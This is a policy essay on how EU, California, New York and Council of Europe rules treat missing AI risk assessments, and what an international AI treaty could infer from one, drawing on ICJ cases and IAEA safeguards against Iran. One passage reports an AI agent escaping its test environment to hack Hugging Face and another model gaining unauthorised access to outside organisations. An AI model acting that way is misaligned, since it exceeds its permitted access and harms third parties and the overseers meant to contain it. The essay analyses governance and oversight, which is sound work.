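Companies that build the most capable AI models must write risk assessments under European Union and California law, and New York will require much the same from 1 January 2027. A company without the required documents risks a fine, but these laws don't treat a missing document as proof that the company's model is dangerous. EU product liability law goes further and requires courts to presume that a product is defective if its manufacturer withholds evidence. All these rules bind companies, or states as regulators, and none is an agreement between states on limiting AI training.

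### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and adds duties for those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable or widespread enough to threaten things like public health or safety on a large scale. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the law presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though the company can try to rebut this.

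This threshold serves as a preliminary assessment. Costa Rica and Nicaragua argued for years about whether a road had looked risky in 2010, whereas an AI company only has to count operations. The count is a crude guide to danger, so the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

The company must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen before training ends. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also requires the company to test the model, document its attempts to make the model misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, releasing or using it. *Article 53* (European Commission) requires the company to keep technical documentation that covers training, testing and the results, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, must keep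 the documents confidential, so neither the public nor a rival company can read them.

Article 55 leaves open the form of the risk assessment and the deadline for finishing it. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets both for companies that choose to sign. A signatory first writes a general framework for handling risk, then a Model Report for each model. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that this report must reach the AI Office before the model goes on the market. The company may deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it is acting in good faith and has already sent an interim version.

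A Model Report must justify the company's view that the remaining risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The International Court of Justice has never required this much of an environmental impact assessment. The AI Office receives the report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions, while the public gets at most a summary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter's minimum standard far above the industry's previous practice.

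A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. But to fine the company, the Commission must find that it broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

### Models that never leave the company

The Act's definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. If the company later releases the model, its assessment must also cover risks from development, and the Code calls for lighter tests at points during development that the company sets in advance. How the rules apply to a model that the company never releases and only its own staff use is much less clear.

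The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. But that passage concerns a company that builds the model into its own AI system and then sells that system or puts it into service. The Commission's *General FAQ* extends the rules to internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A company that used an unreleased model solely to speed up its own research, in an office outside Europe, could argue that neither passage applies.

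Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that, in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found the documents that both companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers these events. A duty to write an assessment before release is of little use if the harm happens during testing.

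### What a missing document costs in Europe

The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million.

The maximum fine is the same whether a company breaks the rules on assessing risk, ignores a request for a document, or supplies an incomplete or misleading one. So a company cannot lower its maximum fine by hiding a bad assessment. It might still prefer the fine if it feared that the assessment would lead the Commission to order the model off the market. But the Commission can demand access to the model and run its own evaluation, and it can fine the company again for refusing. In *Pulp Mills*, only Uruguay and the mill had comparable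 access to the discharge pipe.

These powers are new, and the European Commission seems in no hurry to use the harshest ones. It calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice". It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Staffing may also limit what the Commission can do. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

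### California and New York

California's *SB 53* took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that earned over $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. These companies must write, follow and publish a framework for their most advanced models. The framework covers how they assess catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people in a single incident.

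When the company releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of those risks. It may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. For risks from internal use, the company sends confidential summaries of its assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Lawmakers dropped a plan to make these assessments public, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. California deals with internal use more directly than the EU does, but officials may learn of a risk only after staff have been using the model for weeks.

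California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, for instance if a company never publishes its framework, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains. Lawmakers lowered the maximum from $10 million. Even for the smallest company the main duties cover, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, so damage to the company's reputation would probably hurt it more than the penalty.

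Even when the required documents exist, the company can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, or for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The penalty for breaking the framework has less effect on a company that promises little in it. The Court left a similar gap when it let each state decide what its environmental impact assessments contain.

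New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The original would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act is mainly about transparency, and requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. It applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended act closely tracks California's law in many respects.

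Penalties under New York's RAISE Act can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so New York may still require more than California does.

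### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, drafted a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. It had 21 signatories by 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and the EU had ratified it a month earlier.

The treaty enters into force at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count toward those three. At the end of June 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed the EU's ratification but no date of entry into force.

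The convention requires each state to have measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Those measures must include documenting the risks and, where appropriate, testing systems before first use. Each state decides who writes the documents and who reads them, and it may apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or deal with those companies in some other way. The convention sets no fine for a missing document. Parties report to a conference of the parties on what they have done, and if two of them disagree about the treaty, they must settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choosing. Because no court has to rule, the question of who bears the burden of proof may never come up.

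The convention does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, and it does not cover national defence at all. The AI Act also excludes systems for military and national security purposes. A government that trained a powerful model for its own armed forces would therefore not have to carry out a risk assessment under either text.

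| Rule | Before or during training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Notice to the Commission; lighter tests at points the company sets | Disputed if the model stays inside the company | Model Report to the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework, but no separate assessment of each model | Confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months | Published report with summaries of risk assessments |
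| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Published safety protocols | Largely follows California | Largely follows California |
| Council of Europe convention | Mostly excluded | Left to each state | Left to each state, with testing where appropriate |

None of these rules requires a company to have a risk assessment approved by someone else before it starts a training run. They also don't give a foreign government the right to demand the assessment, even if its citizens are at risk.

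### When withheld evidence makes a product defective

Under the AI Act and the two state laws, lacking a required document is itself an offence, so the regulator does not have to show that the model is dangerous. A person injured by an AI system, however, needs a way to prove that the system was at fault.

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 counts software, including AI systems, as a product. EU countries must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for injury from a defective product even if it was not careless. The burden of proof still starts, as usual, with the injured person, who must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

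Suppose an insulin pump uses AI to calculate doses, and a patient falls into a coma after an overdose. The patient sues, but the manufacturer has the test results. The directive deals with this in stages:

1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the pump's dose history and a doctor's report.
2. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it has, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. Judges must take steps to protect trade secrets.
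3. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the pump was defective.
4. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, for example by proving that the pump worked properly and that the patient had entered the wrong weight.

The International Court of Justice has never applied this kind of rebuttable presumption to an environmental study. The presumption resembles the milder reversal of the burden of proof that Judge Weeramantry proposed in 1995, because the claimant must first present some real evidence. It is easier to justify than his proposal because the manufacturer can avoid it by handing over its files.

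Even after a refusal to disclose, the patient still has to link the overdose to the defect. The directive lets the court presume that link too, if the product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect. That test is hard to apply when the court has only presumed a defect and nobody knows what it was. The directive has a further presumption for such cases. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, in particular because the technology is complex, the patient only has to show that a defect, or the link, is likely.

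The presumption in step 3 covers evidence the manufacturer has. An order can make the company compile existing data into a new document, but the company cannot hand over the results of a test that nobody ran. The presumption therefore applies to a manufacturer that hides its risk assessment but may not apply to one that never wrote it. If the aim is to get assessments written, the rule should surely be stricter on the second manufacturer.

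Another of the directive's presumptions partly closes this gap. A court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The recitals, which explain the directive's articles, give the example of a product that lacks the legally required means to log its own operation. In that case, the absence of a record counts against the manufacturer. It is unclear whether a court would treat the AI Act's duty to assess systemic risk in the same way. A manufacturer would certainly point out that this duty, set out in Article 55, protects society in general, whereas a duty to test insulin pumps protects patients.

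Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, so a government could not use it to recover the cost of widespread AI-assisted fraud.

### The proposal that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022, the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for fault-based claims. It was meant to cover cases that product liability does not, such as when a company's recruitment software rejects a qualified applicant because of her ethnicity.

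If a company disobeyed an order to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, the court would have presumed that the company had broken the relevant duty of care. The court could then have presumed that this fault influenced what the system did, if that was reasonably likely and the claimant had shown that the system's output caused the damage. Withholding evidence would therefore have helped to establish fault first, where a missing study is most informative, and only then causation.

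The drafters explained in a recital that a company's failure to file required documents with the authorities would not trigger the presumption of causation in a claim for physical injury, because the duty to file was not directly intended to prevent that injury. This reasoning is sensible for a duty to file documents but less convincing for a duty to assess risk, because an assessment is meant to find dangers in time to prevent them. Anyone who wants a missing assessment to affect proof would therefore do well to state what the assessment is supposed to prevent.

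In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The withdrawal is weak evidence that governments reject presumptions about missing evidence, because they had just adopted similar ones in the Product Liability Directive. But it leaves victims whose claims fall outside product liability dependent on each country's own rules of evidence.

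### A report can exist and still fall short

Penalties and presumptions are both remedies for a missing or hidden document. The risk reports of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrate a different problem. Anthropic publishes these reports under its own safety policy and has let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, review the section on how much AI is speeding up AI research.

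METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. The report relied partly on a survey about use of the model, and METR criticised the sample size, the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic would still have complied with a rule that required only that a report exist.

The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and covered use inside the company as well as by customers. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in a private version that METR could read was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

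The public version of Anthropic's risk report made the company seem further from doubling its pace of research than the private version suggested. This matters because Anthropic's policy sets an early warning threshold for AI-driven research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, calls it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. The public report therefore understated a warning sign, how fast AI was speeding up research, but was not necessarily wrong about the overall danger.

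METR could notice the difference only because Anthropic had voluntarily shared the private version. In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina could take its own samples from the river, but nobody outside an AI company can measure how much faster its researchers are working.

Even with this access, METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted it, with the stated aim of removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where experts might disagree.

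It would be unfair to presume that the redacted pages contained bad news. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is commercially convenient but also plausible on safety grounds, because publishing a faster way to build AI could speed up what the report warns about. The International Court of Justice was similarly unwilling to assume the worst when the United Kingdom kept its naval orders secret in *Corfu Channel*. The EU's Code of Practice offers a better solution than a presumption, because under it the regulator receives the full report and the public receives at most a summary. This works when the regulator has authority over the company and doesn't run an AI laboratory itself.

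## Could an AI agreement make a missing assessment count as evidence?

An AI agreement could make a missing risk assessment count as evidence, because states can agree in advance what a treaty body may conclude when a party cannot produce one. They have already agreed to something similar in nuclear safeguards, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can report a state to the Security Council because inspectors cannot verify that it has not diverted nuclear material. The leading draft AI treaty instead relies mainly on approval before training. A missing assessment is good evidence only if honest parties nearly always have one, and it cannot reveal a training run that nobody knows about.

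### Five possible clauses

Suppose an agreement bans AI training runs above a certain size and requires a written risk assessment for any job on AI chips large enough to exceed that limit, whatever its purpose. Inspectors then learn that a data centre ran 2,000 chips continuously for a month, and nobody can find an assessment. The host government says the chips were running an existing model to answer customers' questions. A rival government suspects a banned training run.

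The agreement could deal with the missing assessment in five ways, from weakest to strongest:

1. The absence is a breach in itself, as it was for Costa Rica's road.
2. The state must deposit the assessment with a treaty body before the job starts. The South China Sea tribunal enforced a similar duty when it held China in breach for not communicating an assessment.
3. The treaty body may draw an adverse inference, much as the International Court of Justice counted missing studies against Japan in *Whaling*.
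4. The absence raises a rebuttable presumption that the state carried out a banned run. The EU's Product Liability Directive presumes a defect in a similar way when a manufacturer withholds evidence.
5. No run may start without approval, just as nobody may dump waste at sea without a permit under the London Protocol.

Under the first clause, the rival government can easily win on the missing assessment, but it still has to prove that the chips were training a model. The second clause settles whether the assessment existed, because the treaty body can check whether it has a copy. It also stops a government from writing one after a dispute starts.

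Unlike the first two clauses, the third would help prove the banned run itself. Under it, the treaty body could weigh the missing assessment together with other evidence, such as electricity use that did not fall at night when most customers were asleep. The rival government would still bear the burden of proof.

The fourth clause moves the burden of proof to the data centre's government, which must prove that the chips were serving customers. *Pulp Mills* does not rule this out, since the Court only refused to read a reversal of the burden into a treaty that did not contain one. The government can also get the computer logs far more easily than its rival can.

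The fifth clause requires the operator to persuade someone before the danger arises. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI similarly called on AI laboratories to prove that their safeguards work before they cross each new capability threshold. But a duty to get approval would not settle the dispute about the data centre, because the government says it trained nothing and so had nothing to submit. Even the strictest agreement therefore needs a rule about what can be inferred from a missing document.

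### How much does a missing assessment prove?

Whether a missing assessment counts as evidence of a violation depends on how often compliant parties also lack one. As an invented example, suppose the treaty body puts the chance that a given job was a banned run at 20 percent before it asks for the assessment. Suppose 80 percent of violators lack an assessment, compared with 20 percent of compliant parties. If the assessment turns out to be missing, the chance that the job was a banned run rises to 50 percent.

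Out of 100 such jobs, 20 are banned runs and 80 are lawful, and 16 jobs in each group have no assessment. Half of the 32 jobs without an assessment are therefore banned runs, so a missing assessment raises the probability that a job is a banned run from 20 to 50 percent.

If compliant parties are disorganised and lack the document 60 percent of the time, the absence says much less. If they almost never lack it, the absence says a great deal:

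| How often compliant parties lack the document | Banned runs without it, per 100 jobs | Lawful jobs without it, per 100 jobs | Probability of a banned run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16 | 48 | 25% |
| 20% | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 2% | 16 | 1.6 | 91% |

The drafters can influence how many honest operators fail to produce an assessment. Few will fail if the assessment is short and easy to file and the treaty body sends reminders. A 400-page form would make a missing assessment weaker evidence, because more honest operators would fail to complete it.

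A presumption applies regardless of these differences. If compliant parties lack the document 60 percent of the time, a body that presumed a violation whenever the document was missing would start out wrong in three out of four such cases. The accused states could rebut the presumption, but a government that lost its assessment may have lost its logs too. An adverse inference is safer because the body can give the absence as much weight as it deserves.

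Even at 50 percent, the rival government has not shown that a banned run is more likely than not, so it needs other evidence. If the pattern of electricity use is four times as common in banned runs as in lawful jobs, it would raise the probability from 50 to 80 percent, provided the two clues are independent.

The starting estimate is the weak point of this calculation. A friendly government might start at 5 percent and a hostile one at 60. With the original figures for missing documents, they would reach about 17 and 86 percent, and neither would persuade the other. The agreement should therefore state in advance what happens when an assessment is missing.

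### When inspectors cannot rule out diversion

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, meaning checks that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement requires each state to keep accounts of its material. Inspectors check the accounts with their own measurements and report how much material is unaccounted for.

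A gap in nuclear material accounts does not show where the material went. The missing uranium could be in a weapons laboratory or a mislabelled drum, or the gap could be a clerical error. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) notes that diversion is likely to be difficult to prove definitively.

Under paragraph 19 of the standard agreement, the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors may report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board does not have to find that the state diverted anything. It may also take other measures, such as suspending the agency's assistance.

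The paragraph also protects the state by requiring the Board to take account of how much assurance the safeguards have provided and to give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. However, the state cannot take the Board's finding to arbitration under paragraph 22, as it can with most other disputes. Paragraph 18 lets the Board demand urgent action without waiting for any dispute to end.

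Paragraph 19 does not quite match any of the five clauses. Like a presumption, it makes the inspected state bear the consequences of missing evidence, but the Board reports only that it lacks assurance. It does not have to declare that an uncooperative state is building a bomb, which makes the rule easier to defend than a presumption of guilt.

Iran's safeguards agreement has been in force since 15 May 1974 (IAEA, *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*), and its Article 19 corresponds to paragraph 19. The Board's resolution of 12 June 2025, published as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), explains why the Board relied on that article. The agency had concluded that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. Iran had not credibly explained uranium particles at undeclared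 sites. The agency could not tell whether the material had been used up, mixed with declared material or kept outside safeguards.

The Board had already passed five resolutions since 2020 calling on Iran to co-operate. It now found that Iran's failures to co-operate amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and, separately, that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. The new resolution passed by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The Board put off reporting the matter to the Security Council.

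Besides the missing paperwork, these findings rested on the particles inspectors had found, and the resolution also mentions that Iran had cleaned up sites and given inaccurate explanations. The case therefore supports letting a treaty body weigh missing information alongside physical evidence, but it gives much less support to presuming a violation from a missing document alone.

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month, and Iran suspended co-operation with the agency. After the Board passed another resolution in November, Iran formally cancelled an arrangement for resuming inspections at the bombed sites (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). In June 2026 the Board repeated its Article 19 finding in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026). By then inspectors had been unable to check Iran's declared stock of enriched uranium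 for about a year.

The Board finally voted to report Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely, because China and Russia opposed the decision and can veto any response.

Iran's ambassador said that the military strikes had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible". An honest government could say the same about a bombed data centre, so an AI agreement should excuse a party that, through no fault of its own, cannot produce evidence. The excuse should cover only the evidence that the damage prevents the party from producing. Iran also withheld updated reports on its nuclear material, though it could presumably have supplied at least some information without sending anyone into a ruined building.

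### What the draft AI treaties contain

The Council of Europe's convention is the only binding international treaty on AI, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), and its risk framework is not aimed at the capabilities of general-purpose models. Clauses on dangerous training runs exist only in proposals. An early proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

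A much fuller draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the draft's fifteen articles.

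The draft combines the second and fifth clauses. Before any run above 10^22 operations, the state must send a report to the Coalition Technical Body, a treaty body. American and Chinese inspectors must also approve the run in writing, at the facility. The treaty body may refuse the run if the state does not give it enough access to the data.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the report on a training run must include the training code, the training data and an estimate of the number of operations. The draft does not require a risk assessment, although the treaty body may ask for further documents. A state could therefore describe a run in full without saying what might go wrong.

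The draft does contain a presumption, but it concerns the purpose of a training run. Unauthorised development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". If a company secretly trains a model larger than the limits allow to design batteries, nobody has to prove that the company wanted superintelligence. The draft does not provide for rebuttal. The same presumption appears in *Article II*, a version of the draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superintelligence.

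This presumption would not help with the data centre, because it applies only once someone has shown that a run broke the limits, which is the fact in dispute. The draft's articles on training, inspections and disputes do not make a missing report evidence of a banned run. A party has five days to clarify another party's concern, but the draft does not say what anyone may infer if that party stays silent. The third clause would fit naturally there.

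Another part of the draft, cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), comes closer to paragraph 19. It requires operators to power off hardware when verification cannot provide assurance. A lack of evidence is then enough to require a shutdown, and nobody has to decide whether the operator cheated.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements and find that four include approval by an authority before training. Their comparison covers technical measures such as inspections and chip tracking, but not legal questions. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) proposes limits that outsiders can verify and audit. Such measures would produce the records that a rule about missing evidence would depend on.

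### What the clause should specify

The trigger for the assessment must be easier to prove than the violation. If only training runs required an assessment, the treaty body would have to prove that a training run had taken place before it could call the assessment missing. A better trigger is the number of chips multiplied by the time they run.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. By the same arithmetic, 1,600 could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 in about a week. Inspectors can count chips and read electricity meters without knowing what the chips are computing. This trigger would cover a lot of ordinary commercial work, so an operator that only serves customers should be able to file a one-page statement saying so.

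For training runs, the agreement should list what the assessment must contain, as the Espoo Convention does for environmental studies. Otherwise a government could file two vague paragraphs and say it had complied. The list could include the location of the chips, the planned number of operations and the purpose of the run. It should also cover the dangers the operator considered, the tests it will carry out during training, the results that would make it stop the run, and what it does not know.

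The treaty body should issue a dated receipt for every assessment. The operator could deposit a digital fingerprint of the assessment, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if anyone alters the file. Operators would file a new version when their plans changed, but they could not quietly replace the old one.

The fingerprint also makes it easier to keep a deposited assessment confidential. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a state may keep particularly sensitive design information on its own premises as long as inspectors can examine it there. An AI operator could likewise keep the full assessment in a safe at the data centre and send the treaty body only the fingerprint and a summary. In a dispute, inspectors would read the file on site and check that it matched the fingerprint.

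The agreement must also say what counts as a rebuttal. The data centre's government could produce logs from the time, or let inspectors rerun a sample of the work it says the chips were doing. If the agreement includes a presumption, the government should only have to show that a lawful explanation is more likely than not. An assessment written afterwards should not cure the breach, though the treaty body could still read it for information about the job. The agreement should set a firm deadline, because "every reasonable opportunity" could otherwise last for years.

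Finally, the agreement should limit what a party may do about a missing assessment. The MIRI draft lets parties sabotage or bomb AI facilities as a last resort, where there is "credible evidence" of work towards superintelligence. A missing assessment should never be enough to justify such an attack. In the first example above, a government that attacked on this evidence alone would hit a lawful data centre half the time.

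### Sham assessments

A government that wants to cheat can file a convincing assessment for a small training run and then carry out a much larger one. If violators learn to file as reliably as everyone else, so that both groups lack an assessment 20 percent of the time, then a missing assessment gives the treaty body no evidence of a violation, and the probability of a violation stays at 20 percent.

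A government could file a false assessment instead of leaving one missing, which is a serious objection to relying on missing documents alone. But inspectors can check a false assessment's claims. Suppose it describes a week's work on 16 chips, and the electricity meter shows that hundreds of chips ran for a month. The government then has to explain a false statement, which is harder than explaining a lost file. The agreement should therefore punish a false assessment at least as severely as a missing one. The EU's AI Act similarly sets the same maximum fine for misleading documents and withheld ones.

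An assessment can also state the size of a training run accurately but cover its dangers carelessly. A rule about missing documents won't reveal this, so someone competent has to read the assessment before training starts. That is a good argument for requiring approval.

### Runs that nobody knows about

No one can request an assessment of a training run they don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden computing capacity will be the first problem to become unmanageable as violations require less computing. They report that satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A data centre with 5,000 H100s running at full speed could exceed the MIRI draft's limit in less than three days.

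There are also many chips to keep track of. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

The MIRI draft requires states to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and to update the register at least every 90 days. It also protects whistleblowers. If one reveals an unregistered cluster, the missing assessment hardly matters, because hiding the chips is already a breach and is much stronger evidence of bad intent. The objection is therefore largely right, but an evidentiary clause is still useful, mainly for data centres that inspectors know about but whose work is in dispute.

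### Trade secrets and military secrets

A good assessment might describe a new training method that a rival could copy. The MIRI draft increases this risk because the treaty body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China, whose companies compete. Article IV of the version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more cautious, and lets the treaty body share information about a declared run only if it finds a violation.

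By contrast, AI 2040's *Plan A* would make all AI research public. Operators would then have much less to hide, but governments outside the agreement would also gain access to new methods.

Letting inspectors read the assessment on site is a better compromise. The treaty body should draw an inference only if the government refuses this too, since a government may have an innocent reason for not sending a file abroad. Inspectors will still learn some secrets, and they may have worked for a competitor or may later join one, so the agreement would need rules about whom the treaty body can hire and what they may do afterwards.

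Military data centres are a harder case. The IAEA's standard agreement lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a permitted military use, typically submarine fuel, without revealing classified details of that use. A similar exception for AI would be a large loophole, because the chips an army uses to plan supply routes can also be used to train a banned model. If governments insist on the exception, they should at least have to let inspectors confirm how many chips there are and how long they run.

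### Harm that does not flow downstream

Argentina knew which river the Orion mill might pollute and could take samples from it. But someone could copy an AI model trained in one country and use it to attack hospitals on another continent, and the victims might never learn which model was involved. The customary duty to assess the risk of transboundary harm is hard to apply to AI models, because the state where a model is trained may be unable to identify which other states are at risk.

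An agreement can avoid the problem of tracing an injury to a training run by banning runs that exceed a set limit. A party would then only have to show that a run exceeded the limit. Nuclear safeguards work similarly, since the IAEA's Board does not ask whether missing uranium has harmed anyone.

However, the size of a run is only a rough guide to its danger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After four years that number would be 81 times lower, so a run of about 1.2 × 10^22 operations could achieve what once took 10^24. Their draft treaty tries to slow this decline by restricting research, and it lets the treaty body change the thresholds. The trigger for the assessment would have to change with the thresholds, or parties would soon be filing assessments for the wrong runs.

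### Findings that come too late

The IAEA's Board took almost 15 months after its finding against Iran to report to the Security Council. An AI company could train and release a model in that time, and once other people have copies, no ruling can recover them.

The MIRI draft sets much shorter deadlines. A state must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and clarify it within five days. If the draft's Executive Council calls for an inspection, the state must grant access within 24 hours. But the Council has to agree on the inspection first, which could take much longer than the inspection itself.

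The best response to a missing assessment is an automatic pause, in which the operator switches off the chips until it produces the assessment or shows what the chips are doing. The pause can start within days because nobody has to find a violation first. It resembles the urgent action that the IAEA's Board can demand under paragraph 18. If the suspicion is wrong, the operator loses some money and can then restart the chips.

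A pause can also hurt people who depend on the data centre. If its chips help a hospital read scans, switching them off may do more harm than the missing assessment gives reason to expect from leaving them on. The agreement could stop all training but let existing models keep running under an inspector's supervision.

### States that refuse to go to court

The International Court of Justice cannot hear a case without the states' consent, and a state may refuse to take part in other proceedings, as China did in the South China Sea arbitration. A treaty body partly solves these problems because states accept its powers when they join. For example, the IAEA's Board did not need Iran's permission to make its Article 19 finding.

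Paragraph 22 excludes arbitration, which makes the process faster but leaves a wrongly accused state without an independent judge. An AI agreement could keep the pause in force while a small panel reviewed the evidence, with a deadline of perhaps a month.

Acting against the strongest members is much harder. The Executive Council in the MIRI draft starts with only the United States and China, and must agree unanimously before it can order a challenge inspection. The draft's inspection rules don't stop a member from voting on its own case, so each country could block an inspection of its own sites.

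The drafters could reverse the voting rule, so that a missing assessment leads to an inspection unless every Council member votes against it. World Trade Organization members adopted a similar rule for panel reports, which take effect unless all members agree to reject them or a party appeals. The United States and China might refuse to sign an agreement with such a rule, but without it the clause would bind mainly weaker states.

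Even then, a powerful government could turn the inspectors away. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that if an agreement's members cannot switch off each other's AI development, their main reason to comply will be that a violation would damage their reputation. A deposit system would help, because other governments could see from the treaty body's records that an assessment was missing, without having to trust a rival's intelligence service. But bad publicity is not always enough. Repeated criticism from the IAEA's Board, for example, did not make Iran co-operate.
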